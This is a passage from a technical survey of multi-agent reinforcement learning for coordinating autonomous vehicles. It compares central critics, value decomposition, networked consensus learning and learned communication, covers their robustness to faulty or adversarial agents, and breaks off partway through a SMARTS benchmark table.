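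Relative overgeneralisation also persists with a central critic. Lyu and colleagues tested central and decentralised critics on the Climb Game, in which two agents score 11 if both choose the first action and −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. Against a partner who plays at random, the first action averages −6.3. The central critic soon learned the correct value of the best pair of actions, but with either critic the agents settled on a safe pair worth 5. A central controller found the best pair every time. Two cars that could trade places in a double merge face the same problem. The critic may have the correct value for crossing together while both cars still learn to stay in their lanes.

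These theorems assume that the critics have converged, which real critics never fully do. An independent critic must average the same −10s and 4s to reach 0.5, and its average lags behind while the other cars' behaviour keeps changing. A central critic's targets are steadier. Lyu and colleagues describe a trade-off between an independent critic's outdated values and a central critic's noisier policy updates, and they expect neither to be better in every case. The five-player Hanabi result is consistent with this, since a critic that receives the hidden cards may learn good values much sooner.

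In their experiments, the two kinds of critic performed alike on most tasks, including a merging task. Independent critics were more reliable on two navigation tasks, Cross and Antipodal. As in much ordinary driving, agents in these tasks mostly head straight for their goals and need to coordinate for only a few steps to avoid a collision. On a task where two agents had to catch a moving target together, the central critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12.

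Many CTDE programs give the critic the true state of the simulator instead of the agents' histories. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can push the policy in the wrong direction when agents have to gather information. Suppose a car can turn a camera towards its blind spot before changing lane. Looking gives the car new information but doesn't change the road, so a critic that receives only the state of the road gives the same value whether or not the car has looked, and looking earns no credit. Lyu and colleagues propose giving the critic both the state and the histories, which removes the bias but increases variance even further. They add that the bias rarely shows in many popular benchmarks because little is hidden from the agents. It is more likely to matter in driving, where much is hidden.

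### VDN and QMIX: a team value from individual ones

In another family of CTDE methods, each car estimates the value of its own actions and picks the one with the highest value, as in Q-learning, without an actor or a critic. A central component combines these estimates into a value for the whole team, and training uses the team's reward to update them all. The method works only if the cars' individual highest-valued actions together form the best joint action for the team.

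Value-decomposition networks, or VDN, meet this condition by adding:

Q_tot = Q₁(τ₁, u₁) + Q₂(τ₂, u₂) + … + Qₙ(τₙ, uₙ)

Each Qᵢ depends only on car i's history and action. The cars get no individual rewards, so the program compares the sum of the Qᵢ with the team's reward and passes the error back through the addition, which splits the credit among the cars. Raising any Qᵢ raises the sum, so each car can maximise its own Qᵢ without information from the others. In Sunehag and colleagues' two-agent tasks, this method did much better than either central control or fully independent learning.

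Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observed that a plain sum is stricter than necessary. Their algorithm, QMIX, accepts any combination in which a higher Qᵢ never lowers the total: ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every car. One round of training goes like this:

1. Each car picks its highest-valued action, or now and then a random one, and the program stores the episode in a replay buffer.
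2. A *mixing network* combines the values of the chosen actions into Q_tot. Its weights are never negative, which guarantees the condition above.
3. The program compares Q_tot with the target r + γ max Q_tot, where the maximum is over joint actions at the next step, and adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared error.

Finding the maximum in step 3 takes little computation because each car picks the best of its own actions. With ten cars and four actions each, this takes 40 comparisons instead of about a million. Separate small networks produce the mixing weights from the simulator's state, so the same individual values can combine differently on an empty road and in a jam. After training, each car needs only its own Qᵢ to choose an action.

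QMIX clearly beat VDN, COMA and independent Q-learning in Rashid and colleagues' StarCraft battles. Yu and colleagues later found that PPO was stronger. On one hard map, QMIX won 9% of games, while independent PPO won 84% and MAPPO won 88%.

### Why both cars yield

The individual values have to rank a car's actions without taking into account what the other cars are doing at that moment. This is harmless when a car approaches a stopped lorry, because braking is right whatever its neighbours do. In the merge game, however, whether a car should go depends entirely on what the other car does.

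If the training data contain the four joint actions equally often, the team earns an average of −7 when car A goes (the mean of −20 and 6) and 3 when it yields (the mean of 6 and 0). The same holds for car B. In the closest additive fit, Go is therefore worth ten points less than Yield for each car. Both cars yield and earn 0, although the team would have earned 6 if only one had gone.

| A and B | True team reward | Closest sum (VDN) | Closest monotonic fit (QMIX) |
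|---|---|---|---|
| Go, Go | −20 | −12 | −20 |
| Go, Yield | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Yield, Go | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Yield, Yield | 0 | 8 | 4 |

The sum misses every entry by 8 and gives the standstill the highest value. QMIX's more flexible mixing gets much closer but cannot represent the game either, because its mixing weights are non-negative. If A's value for Go is at least as high as its value for Yield, the total for (Go, Go) must be at least the total for (Yield, Go), which would require −20 ≥ 6. If A's value for Yield is at least as high, the total for (Yield, Yield) must be at least the total for (Go, Yield), which would require 0 ≥ 6. The best QMIX can do is give all three outcomes without a crash a value of 4. To separate them from the crash, each car's value for Yield must be higher than its value for Go, so both cars yield here too.

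The result depends on which records fill the buffer. If the other car goes with probability q, the additive fit gives Go a value of 6 − 26q and Yield a value of 6q, up to a constant, so Go has the higher value whenever q is below 3/16. Once both cars have learned to yield and choose at random 10% of the time, each goes in only 5% of records. The fit then values Go at 4.7 and Yield at 0.3, so both cars switch to Go and crash until the buffer contains enough crashes for Yield to have the higher value again. If the cars have separate networks and the data already favour A going and B yielding, the fit supports that arrangement and the pair continues to earn 6.

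In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trace failures of this kind to QMIX giving all joint actions equal weight. They propose learning a second, unrestricted team value and giving less weight to joint actions that are clearly not the best, so that the mixing network fits the best one accurately. In one of their examples, the best joint action has a reward of 8, but the reward is −12 if only one agent attempts it. Plain QMIX values the best joint action at −12, and the weighting corrects this.

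They also state a theorem that a small enough weight always recovers the best joint action. The merge game seems to be an exception. A monotonic function can give 6 to all three outcomes without a crash and −20 to the crash, so its only error is on the standstill, which has a small weight. A monotonic function that recovers Go for A and Yield for B would be off by 13 points on both the crash and the reverse order. The weighted fit therefore still has both cars yielding.

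The game exaggerates the problem because its outcome depends on one simultaneous choice. When cars make ten decisions a second, a single step rarely determines how a merge turns out, and the mixing weights can change as soon as one car has edged ahead.

### Where traffic does not fit

All five algorithms let each car act alone after training, but they make different demands during it.

| Algorithm | Central part, used only in training | Reward |
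|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | One critic per car, on all observations and actions | One per car |
| MAPPO | A critic on the whole scene | Shared |
| COMA | A critic on the scene and all actions | Shared |
| VDN | The sum of the cars' values | Shared |
| QMIX | A mixing network with weights that depend on the scene | Shared |

The formal model behind the cooperative methods, as Amato describes it, assumes a fixed, finite set of agents, but at a junction the set changes every few seconds. If each car's observation is a list of 50 numbers and its action has two, a MADDPG critic takes 624 inputs for 12 cars and 2,080 for 40. Yu and colleagues' StarCraft results suggest that critics learn badly from long concatenated inputs like these. QMIX's mixing network has an input slot for each car, which the program still has to fill after the car leaves. VDN handles the changes more easily because it can sum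 the values of whichever cars are present. Critics with attention also accept any number of cars, and MA-POCA uses one for teams whose members come and go.

The shared reward is a bigger obstacle on public roads. A fleet operator can simply add up its cars' rewards. For two private cars, the sum treats (Go, Yield) and (Yield, Go) as equally good, so training may settle on one owner's car always giving way and earning 2 while the other earns 4. Of the five, only MADDPG comes with a separate reward for each car. A programmer could train MAPPO's critic on individual rewards, because PPO needs only a return for each car, but Yu and colleagues tested MAPPO only on cooperative games.

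Central training also requires control of all the learners, or at least a record of what they observed and did. This requirement is easy to meet in a simulator where every car runs the same company's software. Recordings of human drivers, however, contain their positions and speeds but not what they were attending to.

The central critic is used only in training, so on the road each car acts without the extra information the critic had. Two cars that share a deterministic policy and receive identical observations still act alike, whatever critic trained them. Each car must also still handle cars it did not train with. If car A trained with a partner that always yielded, it learned to go, and the central critic will have reinforced that choice at every update.

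Lowe and colleagues noticed that agents can overfit to the others they trained with, particularly in competitive games. They therefore trained several sub-policies for each agent and drew one at random for every episode, so that no agent could rely on a single partner. In the merge game, if half of B's sub-policies always go and the other half always yield, going averages −3 for car A and yielding averages 1, so A learns to yield to everyone. It never crashes, but half its merges end in a standstill. If A could watch B for a moment first, it could go when B held back and yield when B did not, and it would average 3. Training against varied partners teaches a car to be careful, but to do better it needs some sign on the road of what the other driver is about to do.

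## Networked agents: learning by exchange with neighbours

Training a central critic requires collecting every car's observations, actions and rewards in one place. The training program does this in a simulator, but cars from competing manufacturers have no common collector on a public road, and the manufacturers may not want to disclose their cars' rewards. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) proposed two algorithms that need no central collector. In traffic, each car would keep its own critic and, after every learning step, average it with the critics of the cars it can reach by radio.

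### The model and its updates

The model is a Markov game with a communication graph added. Each car is a node, and a link joins two cars that can currently exchange data. The links may change at every step. Each car receives its own reward, which the others do not observe, but all cars pursue one goal, to maximise the average reward across the N cars:

J = long-run average of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

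There is no discounting, because J measures reward per time step over an endless run.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a car can work out how to change its own policy to raise J if it knows Q(s, a), the team's value for state s and joint action a. The car weights its action by the same advantage as in COMA, Aᵢ, which is the team's value for the joint action minus the average over the actions that car i might have chosen instead. COMA, however, gets Q from one central critic. Here each car has only an approximation of Q, with parameters ωᵢ, and its own reward is not enough to learn the team's value. Each time step therefore has three updates:

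1. *Local critic step.* The cars act, and car i receives rᵢ. It computes the error δᵢ = rᵢ − μᵢ + Q(s′, a′; ωᵢ) − Q(s, a; ωᵢ), where μᵢ is a running average of its own rewards and s′ and a′ are the next state and joint action. It then shifts its parameters to ω̃ᵢ = ωᵢ + β · δᵢ · ∇Q, where β is a step size.
2. *Averaging.* Car i sends ω̃ᵢ to its neighbours and receives theirs. Its new parameters are the weighted average Σ cᵢⱼ ω̃ⱼ, taken over itself and its neighbours.
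3. *Local actor step.* Car i computes Aᵢ from its critic and makes its action more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The actor step in the published pseudocode uses the parameters from the previous averaging, so a car can compute this step before new messages arrive.

In the merge game, suppose that A keeps going and B keeps yielding, so that A earns 4 each time and B earns 2. For simplicity, let each critic be a single number, the value of this joint action. Both start at 0, and the step size is 0.1. In the first round, A's critic moves to 0.4 and B's to 0.2, and averaging sets both to 0.3. In the next round they move to 0.67 and 0.47, which average to 0.57. Both critics approach 3, the average reward, although neither car ever receives a 3. A single learner that received 3 every time would hold the same values after each round.

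The second algorithm replaces Q(s, a) with a critic V(s) that values only the state. An error based on a car's own reward would then measure that car's advantage instead of the team's. The cars therefore also learn a model of the average reward and exchange its parameters along with the critic's. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (2026) lists other designs, in which neighbours send critic parameters, actor parameters or both.

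Zhang and colleagues list privacy as an advantage because no car transmits its reward or its policy. With only two cars, however, the protection is weak. In the example, B knows that both critics started at 0 and that the step size is 0.1, so it can work out from A's message of 0.4 that A's reward was 4. This would be harder in a larger network, because B would not know what A had received from its other neighbours.

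### What the proofs cover

Only the rewards are private in this model. Every car observes the full state and, after each step, the actions of all the others. This is the most demanding assumption for traffic, because a car in a double merge would need to know the position and speed of every vehicle, including those hidden behind a lorry, and what each of them had just decided.

The convergence proofs cover *linear* critics, which compute a weighted sum of fixed features. For any fixed set of policies, all the critics converge with probability one to the same parameters, namely those that a single learner with access to every reward would reach. When the policies learn too, they settle at a stable point, which lies close to a local optimum if the linear critic fits the true values well. The main conditions are:

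- Rewards are bounded, every policy gives each action some probability, and the system can get from any state to any other.
- Step sizes shrink over time, and the actors' shrink faster, so that the critics can settle while the policies barely move.
- The weights that each car applies add up to one. The weights that the cars give to any one car's message, including its own, also add up to one on average.
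- The graph is connected on average, and the weights do not depend on the coming reward once the past is known.

A car that leaves a junction for good never returns to its earlier states, so the theorem fits an endless loop of traffic better than a single trip. The number of agents is also fixed. The algorithms can use neural networks as critics, but the proofs do not cover them, and Zhang and colleagues note that convergence is then unclear even for a single agent.

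The other main method in this family is *networked fitted Q*, which learns from a batch of recorded steps. Ordinary fitted Q computes a target for each step (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action), fits a function to all the targets, and repeats with the improved function. In the networked version, each agent computes targets from its own rewards, and the agents exchange messages with their neighbours to fit one common function. *Finite-Sample Analysis For Decentralized Batch Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With Networked Agents* (2018) bounds the error after a finite number of samples and exchanges, both for one cooperative team and for two teams with opposed interests. It leaves general-sum games, the class that includes most traffic, to later work. Zhou and colleagues implemented networked fitted Q for SMARTS, and its SMARTS scores appear with the other comparisons.

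If the agents stop exchanging information too early, they don't fully agree. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that each agent's estimate then has an extra error, on top of the usual errors from limited data and imperfect function approximation. The size of that error depends heavily on the shape of the communication network.

### Four cars in a line

Suppose four cars drive in single file, and each can communicate only with the cars directly in front and behind. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting the weights by the *Metropolis* rule, which needs only local information. The weight on a link is 1 / (1 + d), where d is the larger of the two cars' neighbour counts. Here every link gets 1/3, and each car puts the remaining weight on its own estimate. The first car's estimate is 8 and the others' are 0, so the mean is 2.

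| Exchanges | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.44 | 2.67 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.85 | 2.67 | 1.19 | 0.30 |

Nothing reaches car 4 until the third exchange. From then on, the gap to the mean shrinks by roughly a fifth per exchange, and after 24 exchanges every car is within 1% of the mean.

Longer lines converge much more slowly. With 20 cars, the gap eventually shrinks by only 0.8% per exchange. If the first car holds 40 and the rest hold 0, so that the mean is again 2, every car is within 1% of the mean after about 640 exchanges, which take more than a minute at ten exchanges a second. In long lines, doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of exchanges needed.

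The gap shrinks by a fraction called the network's *spectral gap*, which is about 0.2 for the four cars and 0.008 for the twenty. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) reports that one exchange per time step was enough in simulated electricity networks, and attributes this to the large spectral gap of its graphs. One exchange would probably not have been enough if its agents had formed a long line. If all the cars at a junction can reach one another, the Metropolis weights are all equal and a single exchange gives the exact mean.

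In the algorithms of Zhang and colleagues, the cars exchange parameters with their neighbours once per learning step, rather than repeating the exchange until they agree. Because the step sizes shrink, the averaging eventually brings them into agreement. In a long platoon, though, the last car would train for a long time on a critic that hardly reflects the first car's rewards.

### Exchange in training, messages on the road, and a central critic

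Three different arrangements all involve information passing between cars, and researchers often discuss them together.

| | Networked learning | Learned messages | Central critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes between cars | Parameters of the critics | Signals about the current situation | Observations and actions, which one program collects |
| When | In training | In training and while driving | In training only |
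| Central training program | No | Usually | Yes |
| Examples | The two algorithms above, networked fitted Q | CommNet, NeurComm | MADDPG, MAPPO |

Schmidt and colleagues likewise put communicating agents and centralised training in separate categories. A method can combine them, for example by using a central critic to train cars that send messages. Cars trained by networked learning can still need a radio after training. The policies of Zhang and colleagues take the full state as input, and a car that cannot sense all of it would have to receive the rest from others.

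CommNet, one of the central controllers in SMARTS, is also the standard example of learned messages. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced it for fully cooperative tasks. As described in *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (2023), an encoder turns each agent's observation into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, which the agents send one another. After one or more rounds of messages, a decoder turns the last hidden state into a probability for each action.

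The cars learn what the numbers in their messages mean during training. If car A brakes too late because car B's message was uninformative, training passes the error back through A's network and the message to B's encoder, which learns to send something more useful. Because one car's mistakes change another car's network, the cars' makers would have to train together or at least exchange these corrections. The hidden state has no fixed vocabulary, so a car from outside the training group could not interpret the messages.

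CommNet averages the incoming messages, which loses information about which neighbour sent each one. Suppose a car has three neighbours, and one number in each message is 1 when the sender brakes and 0 otherwise. If one neighbour brakes, the average is 0.33, whether that neighbour is directly ahead or directly behind. The car should brake only in the first case.

Two identical cars with identical observations send identical messages, so messages alone don't break ties. But if each message includes a random number, the cars can learn to let the one with the higher number go first. They then average 3 each, as with the shared coin toss.

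### Platoons and traffic signals

Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, tested several kinds of exchange in traffic. They did not assume that every agent observes the global state, because collecting it over a wide area adds delay and failures. Each agent observes its own surroundings and communicates with its neighbours. The agents train offline, with all agents' rewards available, and their neural networks are frozen before use.

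One of the paper's two ideas is to discount rewards by distance, because an agent with only local information finds distant rewards hard to predict. Agent i maximises the sum of all agents' rewards, with a reward earned d links away weighted by αᵈ. At α = 0.8, a reward four links away keeps 41% of its weight. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (2019) had already used such a *spatial discount*.

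The other idea is NeurComm, a message protocol in which each agent sends its neighbours its observation, its hidden state and its *fingerprint*, the action probabilities it used at the previous step. The fingerprint shows the receiver how its neighbour currently behaves, which reduces non-stationarity. The receiver concatenates the messages instead of averaging them. Information travels one link per step, so what an agent knows about another agent d links away is d − 1 steps old.

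Chu and colleagues used traffic signals as the agents in two of their four tests, one on an artificial grid of 5 × 5 junctions and the other on a map of Monaco with 28 junctions. Each signal chose a phase every five seconds during a simulated rush hour and received a penalty equal to the length of the queues on its incoming lanes.

The other two tests used a platoon of eight cars for 60 seconds, with a decision every 0.1 seconds. The targets were a gap of 20 metres and a common speed. The agents chose among four settings of a standard car-following model rather than controlling the accelerator directly. In "Catch-up" the first car started with a gap three to four times the target, and in "Slow-down" the target speed fell to 15 metres per second over 30 seconds. Every car lost 1,000 points if there was a collision.

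All methods used the same basic learner, the actor-critic method A2C, and trained for a million steps. The table gives the average reward over 50 test episodes (closer to zero is better) and the number of "Slow-down" episodes with a collision.

| Method | What neighbours supply | Grid | Monaco | Catch-up | Slow-down | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurComm | Observation, fingerprint, hidden state | −136 | −226 | −95 | −935 | 13 |
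| CommNet | Observation, averaged hidden states | −165 | −263 | −96 | −951 | 12 |
| DIAL | Observation, learned messages added together | −214 | −339 | −246 | −1,112 | 16 |
| FPrint | Fingerprint only | −156 | −359 | −58 | −698 | 8 |
| IA2C | Nothing while acting | −160 | −370 | −262 | −2,209 | 50 |
| ConseNet | Critic parameters, in training | −188 | −529 | −420 | −1,038 | 23 |

Messages helped most with the traffic signals. On the grid, NeurComm also reduced the average delay at a junction to 68 seconds, compared with 376 for IA2C. The Monaco result is less convincing, because NeurComm had the shortest queues (1.27 vehicles on average, against 1.93 for IA2C) but longer delays than IA2C. Its average delay at a junction was 221 seconds against 147, and trips were delayed by 569 seconds against 295. Chu and colleagues found that the communicating signals had learned to block short entry roads.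 This kept vehicles off the network and added little to the queue lengths, because only a short queue fits on a short road.

The small fingerprint message worked better than the full exchange for the platoons. Chu and colleagues suggest that delayed information may not help in simple tasks where cars have to react immediately. None of the methods was safe, as even the best crashed in 8 of 50 "Slow-down" episodes.

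ConseNet is the closest test of networked learning, because each agent replaces its critic's parameters with the mean over its neighbourhood. It did worse than IA2C in three of the four tests, although in "Slow-down" it more than halved the number of collisions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because averaging is meant to spread private rewards through the network, and here every agent already had all the rewards in training. The agents also observed only their own surroundings, so the convergence theorem did not apply. In Monaco, the averaging mixed the critics of very different junctions, some with two signal phases and others with six.

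A student project at ETH Zürich, *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler, 2025), came to a similar result. It removed the central program from MADDPG and had each agent guess the others' policies from its own observations. It then added critic averaging in two forms, one that replaced each critic with the average and one that only penalised it for differing from its neighbours' critics. The agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding.

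With two or three agents, ordinary MADDPG scored best. With four or five, all methods ended at about the same score, and the decentralised ones learned faster. With ten agents, MADDPG and the overwriting version became unstable. Neither form of averaging beat the decentralised version that had no exchange. Here too all agents received the same reward, so averaging had no private rewards to spread. Only the runs with two or three agents produced effective behaviour, so the larger runs are weak evidence for any of the methods.

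### Connected vehicles in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on connected vehicles mostly uses the communication graph for messages on the road and trains the vehicles with a central program. *DCT-MARL* (2025) controls a platoon in which each car decides at every step which neighbours to listen to, since links can fail. Its critic is used only in training. *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) also trains centrally, and its critic averages the vehicles' features to handle large traffic flows. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) uses PPO with a centralised critic at a simulated intersection and assumes that each car receives the others' states by radio.

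*Reinforcement Learning with Distributed MPC for Fuel-Efficient Platoon Control* (2026) avoids multi-agent training because cars learning together make the problem non-stationary, and data from a whole platoon may be harder to collect than data from one car. It trains a single controller that similar vehicles can share.

*GNN-based Multi-Agent Control of Traffic Shockwaves in Sparse Vehicular Ad-hoc Networks* (2026) is closer to the networked idea. Its vehicles pass messages along a graph and learn to damp stop-and-go waves without information about the traffic as a whole. They damped the waves better and recovered faster than vehicles trained without message passing. The simulation assumed ideal radio links, and the paper leaves delays, lost packets and limited bandwidth to future work.

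In *Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters* (2026), each drone receives information from only two others. A policy trained with three drones also brought swarms of up to 250 together without retraining, but the larger swarms stayed more spread out because information travels slowly through so few links, as it would along a line of cars.

### Brief encounters and lost messages

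The theory allows the graph to change, as long as it stays connected on average. In traffic, the links may not last long enough. If radios reach 300 metres and two cars approach each other at 30 metres per second each, they stay in range for 10 seconds, which allows 100 exchanges at ten a second. That is plenty for four cars but far too few for a line of twenty.

Cars also take their share of the estimate with them when they leave. If car 1 turns off after the second exchange in the example, the other three hold 2.67, 0.89 and 0, and they will settle at 1.19, whereas the mean of the original four values was 2 and the mean of the remaining three cars' starting values was 0.

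The average is distorted when two cars try to exchange messages and only one message arrives. Suppose car A holds 8, car B holds 0, and each gives the other a weight of 1/2. If only B receives a message, A stays at 8 and B moves to 4. After one more complete exchange both hold 6, although the true mean is 4. If only A had received a message, both would have ended at 2. These errors cancel on average if they are equally likely, and the theorem allows for them. It requires the weights a car uses when averaging to add up to one every time, but the weights that all the cars give to any one car's value need to add up to one only on average. A car with a weak transmitter breaks the second condition because the others hear it less often than it hears them, so its rewards count for less.

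Sending whole critics also takes bandwidth. A network with 100,000 parameters of four bytes each is 400 kilobytes. Ten exchanges a second would use 32 megabits per second for each car, and twelve cars at one junction would need nearly 400. The cars could exchange critics less often, but in a short encounter the critics would then agree less closely.

The strongest objection to networked learning is that developers rarely need cars to learn on the road. Chu and colleagues note that online learning is uncommon in such systems because of safety and efficiency concerns. In a simulator, one program already has all the rewards and can compute their mean exactly. Networked learning therefore makes most sense if cars keep learning in real traffic and their makers refuse to pool the data.

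### Rival makers, stubborn cars and false messages

Rival manufacturers would first have to agree on the form of the critic. In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) point out that all agents need the same features or the same network, since averaging two networks with different structures makes no sense.

They also found a more serious weakness, which appears when one agent learns only from its own reward and ignores the critics it receives, but still sends out its own. With linear critics, all the other critics converge to that agent's critic, and the whole network ends up optimising its goal. In the line of four, if car 1 keeps its 8 and never averages, the others hold 3.56, 0.89 and 0 after two exchanges and eventually all reach 8. This can happen without car 1 lying, for example if a software fault stops it from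 applying incoming messages.

Figura and colleagues checked this with neural networks and five agents on a 6 × 6 grid, where each agent had to reach its own target square. After 200 training episodes without an attacker, all five reached their targets. When one agent was stubborn, only that agent reached its target.

Most defences discard extreme values. With a *trimmed mean*, each agent drops the H highest and H lowest values it receives for every parameter, where H is the number of bad neighbours to tolerate. If five neighbours send 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 50, then with H = 1 the agent drops 1.9 and 50 and averages the rest. This defence fails in a line of cars, because a car with two neighbours would discard both messages and learn nothing from them.

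Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, noted that attackers can still shift each parameter a little within the accepted range, and that these small errors add up. In their method, the receiver reduces each neighbour's message to a single number, the error that the neighbour's critic made on the latest step, and trims those numbers instead. The policies then converge to the neighbourhood of a local optimum, provided the attackers' behaviour eventually settles.

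The guarantee requires a (2H + 1)-*robust* network. A network is 3-robust, for example, if any two separate groups of agents include at least one agent with three or more links outside its own group. A line of cars is not even 2-robust, since the first and last cars have one link each. Checking the condition in a large network is computationally hard.

A newer defence, from *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), compares copies of the same message. Every agent sends its parameters to its neighbours, which pass them on. A receiver accepts a set of parameters only if enough identical copies arrive by different routes. The agents then converge to exactly the result they would have reached without an attack, again with linear critics.

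A network of cars can tolerate one corrupted transmission per time step only if every pair of cars has either at least three routes of one or two links between them or no such route, and the pairs with at least three routes connect the whole network. Four cars at a junction, all within range of one another, meet this condition. Each car receives three copies of every other car's parameters, one directly and two through the remaining cars, and accepts a value that appears at least twice. Cars in single file don't meet it, because no pair has more than one such route.

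The extra copies use more bandwidth. In an earlier version for Q-learning, from *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), the data each agent sends can grow with the square of its number of neighbours.

Both versions assume that every agent is honest and that only the links are under attack, so they protect against a jammer or a faulty radio but not against a self-interested manufacturer. Suppose the maker of car A multiplies all of A's rewards by five before training. In the merge game, the average for A going first rises from 3 to 11, while the average for B going first rises only to 7. The cars then learn to let A go first every time. The check accepts A's messages because all copies of each message agree.

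## Comparisons of the paradigms in simulated traffic

In theory, a central critic gives steadier value estimates but noisier policy updates, and exchanging critics spreads information about rewards without any car having to disclose its own. Only experiments can show whether these effects make cars drive better. The ideal experiment would train every method on the same roads with the same observations and rewards and vary only what the cars share, but most published comparisons also vary something else.

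### Central critics on MetaDrive

*COIN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods in three scenes of the MetaDrive simulator. Thirty cars crossed an intersection without traffic lights, 40 used a roundabout, and 20 passed a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one. Every car learned to control its own steering and throttle, and cars that reached their destinations started again elsewhere. The team trained each method eight times and tested each trained version on 20 episodes.

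IPPO and ITD3 are independent learners with shared parameters. ITD3 replaces PPO with TD3, a single-agent method that learns from a replay buffer and uses the lower of two critics' estimates. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destinations, with the percentage that collided in brackets.

| Method | Critic's input | Intersection | Roundabout | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
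| IPPO | The car's own observation | 70 (18) | 67 (11) | 71 (11) |
| CPPO | All cars' information | 66 (24) | 72 (20) | 70 (14) |
| MFPO | Own observation and the neighbours' average state | 70 (19) | 67 (13) | 67 (15) |
| CoPO | Own observation, with a partly shared reward | 75 (16) | 69 (12) | 71 (11) |
| ITD3 | The car's own observation | 73 (22) | 81 (12) | 88 (7) |
| TraCo | Neighbours within 40 metres, through attention | 73 (19) | 72 (14) | 86 (6) |
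| COIN | One critic on the car, another on all cars | 89 (4) | 91 (3) | 96 (2) |

Adding a central critic to PPO (CPPO) changed the success rate by −4, +5 and −1 points in the three scenes. With eight training runs per method, these changes are about one standard error or less. Collisions rose in all three scenes, and the rise at the roundabout is too large to be noise.

Replacing PPO with TD3 made more difference than adding the central critic, raising success by 14 points at the roundabout and 16 at the bottleneck. TD3 reuses earlier data, which can be outdated, but this probably helped more than it hurt because the runs lasted only about a million steps.

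COIN clearly performed best. It builds on TD3 and trains each car with two critics, one for the car's own reward and one for the average reward of all cars. The second critic uses attention to weigh the other cars, and a learned summary of how each pair of cars affects one another. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the attention and the summary, the success rate fell to 68% at the intersection and 80% at the roundabout, slightly below ITD3, which has no central critic. The benefit therefore came from the critic's ability to pick out the relevant cars, not from centralisation alone.

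Peng and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2021, when they introduced CoPO. They tried several central critics at the roundabout. Joining the states of the four nearest cars into one long input made training unstable, and training was steadier with the average of nearby cars' states. The averaging version beat independent PPO at the intersection (68% against 60%) but did worse in the other four scenes. CoPO also did worse with a central critic than without one. The researchers suggest that a central critic does poorly because the neighbours in its input keep changing.

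### Learned drivers and simple rules

Other recent papers compare centrally trained methods with hand-written rules. *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026) tests an intersection with both automated and human-driven vehicles. Two plain versions of MAPPO got 75% and 73% of vehicles through, while a first-come-first-served rule got about 92% through. Vehicles that crossed took about 30 seconds on average with MAPPO, compared with 58 under the rule, but these averages leave out vehicles that never finished.

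The paper's own version of MAPPO got 97.5% of vehicles through and reduced collisions from 3.9% and 6.7% to 0.1%. It gives the network a graph of which routes conflict and an estimate of what the human drivers intend. It also checks each automated car's action before the car carries it out, so part of the safety gain may come from this check rather than from learning.

*CoopDistill* (2026) reports a different order. At its intersection, MAPPO succeeded in 78.5% of episodes, a multi-agent DQN in 74.8% and first-come-first-served in 60%. At its roundabout, the two learned methods reached 97% and 98%, while first-come-first-served reached 48%. Since first-come-first-served beats MAPPO by 17 points in one simulator and loses by 18 in another, a ranking from one test may not hold in the next.

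In *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026), a MADDPG variant and a QMIX variant succeeded in 65% and 69% of tests. These figures correspond to 35 and 31 collisions in about 100 episodes, a difference too small to rank the two methods. The paper's own method, which uses separate planning and driving levels, had no collisions. Training lasted only 900 episodes, which favors methods that learn quickly, and the two older methods might have caught up with more training. Neither this paper nor *SIGN-MAPPO* compares against an independent learner, so their results can't show whether central training itself helped.

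### The SMARTS experiment

Zhou and colleagues included independent learners among the seven algorithms they tested in SMARTS in 2020. The independent learners' results are the paper's main evidence for the claim that sharing information in training helps. Each algorithm trained on three scenarios: a two-way road, where cars start in opposite lanes and drive straight to the far end; the double merge; and an intersection without signals, where cars enter from any of four roads and leave by another. Each scenario had versions with and without background traffic from SUMO.

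The algorithms were two independent learners (DQN and PPO), three methods with central critics (MADDPG, MAAC and MF-AC, which averages over neighbours), the central controller CommNet, and networked fitted Q. All seven used the same observations, actions and reward function. The table shows the percentage of cars that completed their trips, followed by the percentage that collided, over ten test episodes.

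| Algorithm | Two-way | Double merge | Intersection | Two-way, with traffic | Double merge, with traffic | Intersection, with traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 97 / 0 | 23 / 77 | 20 / 83 | 60 / 40 | 23 / 60 | 5 / 92 |
| PPO | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 7 / 10 | 75 / 25 | 98 / 2 | 45 / 50 |
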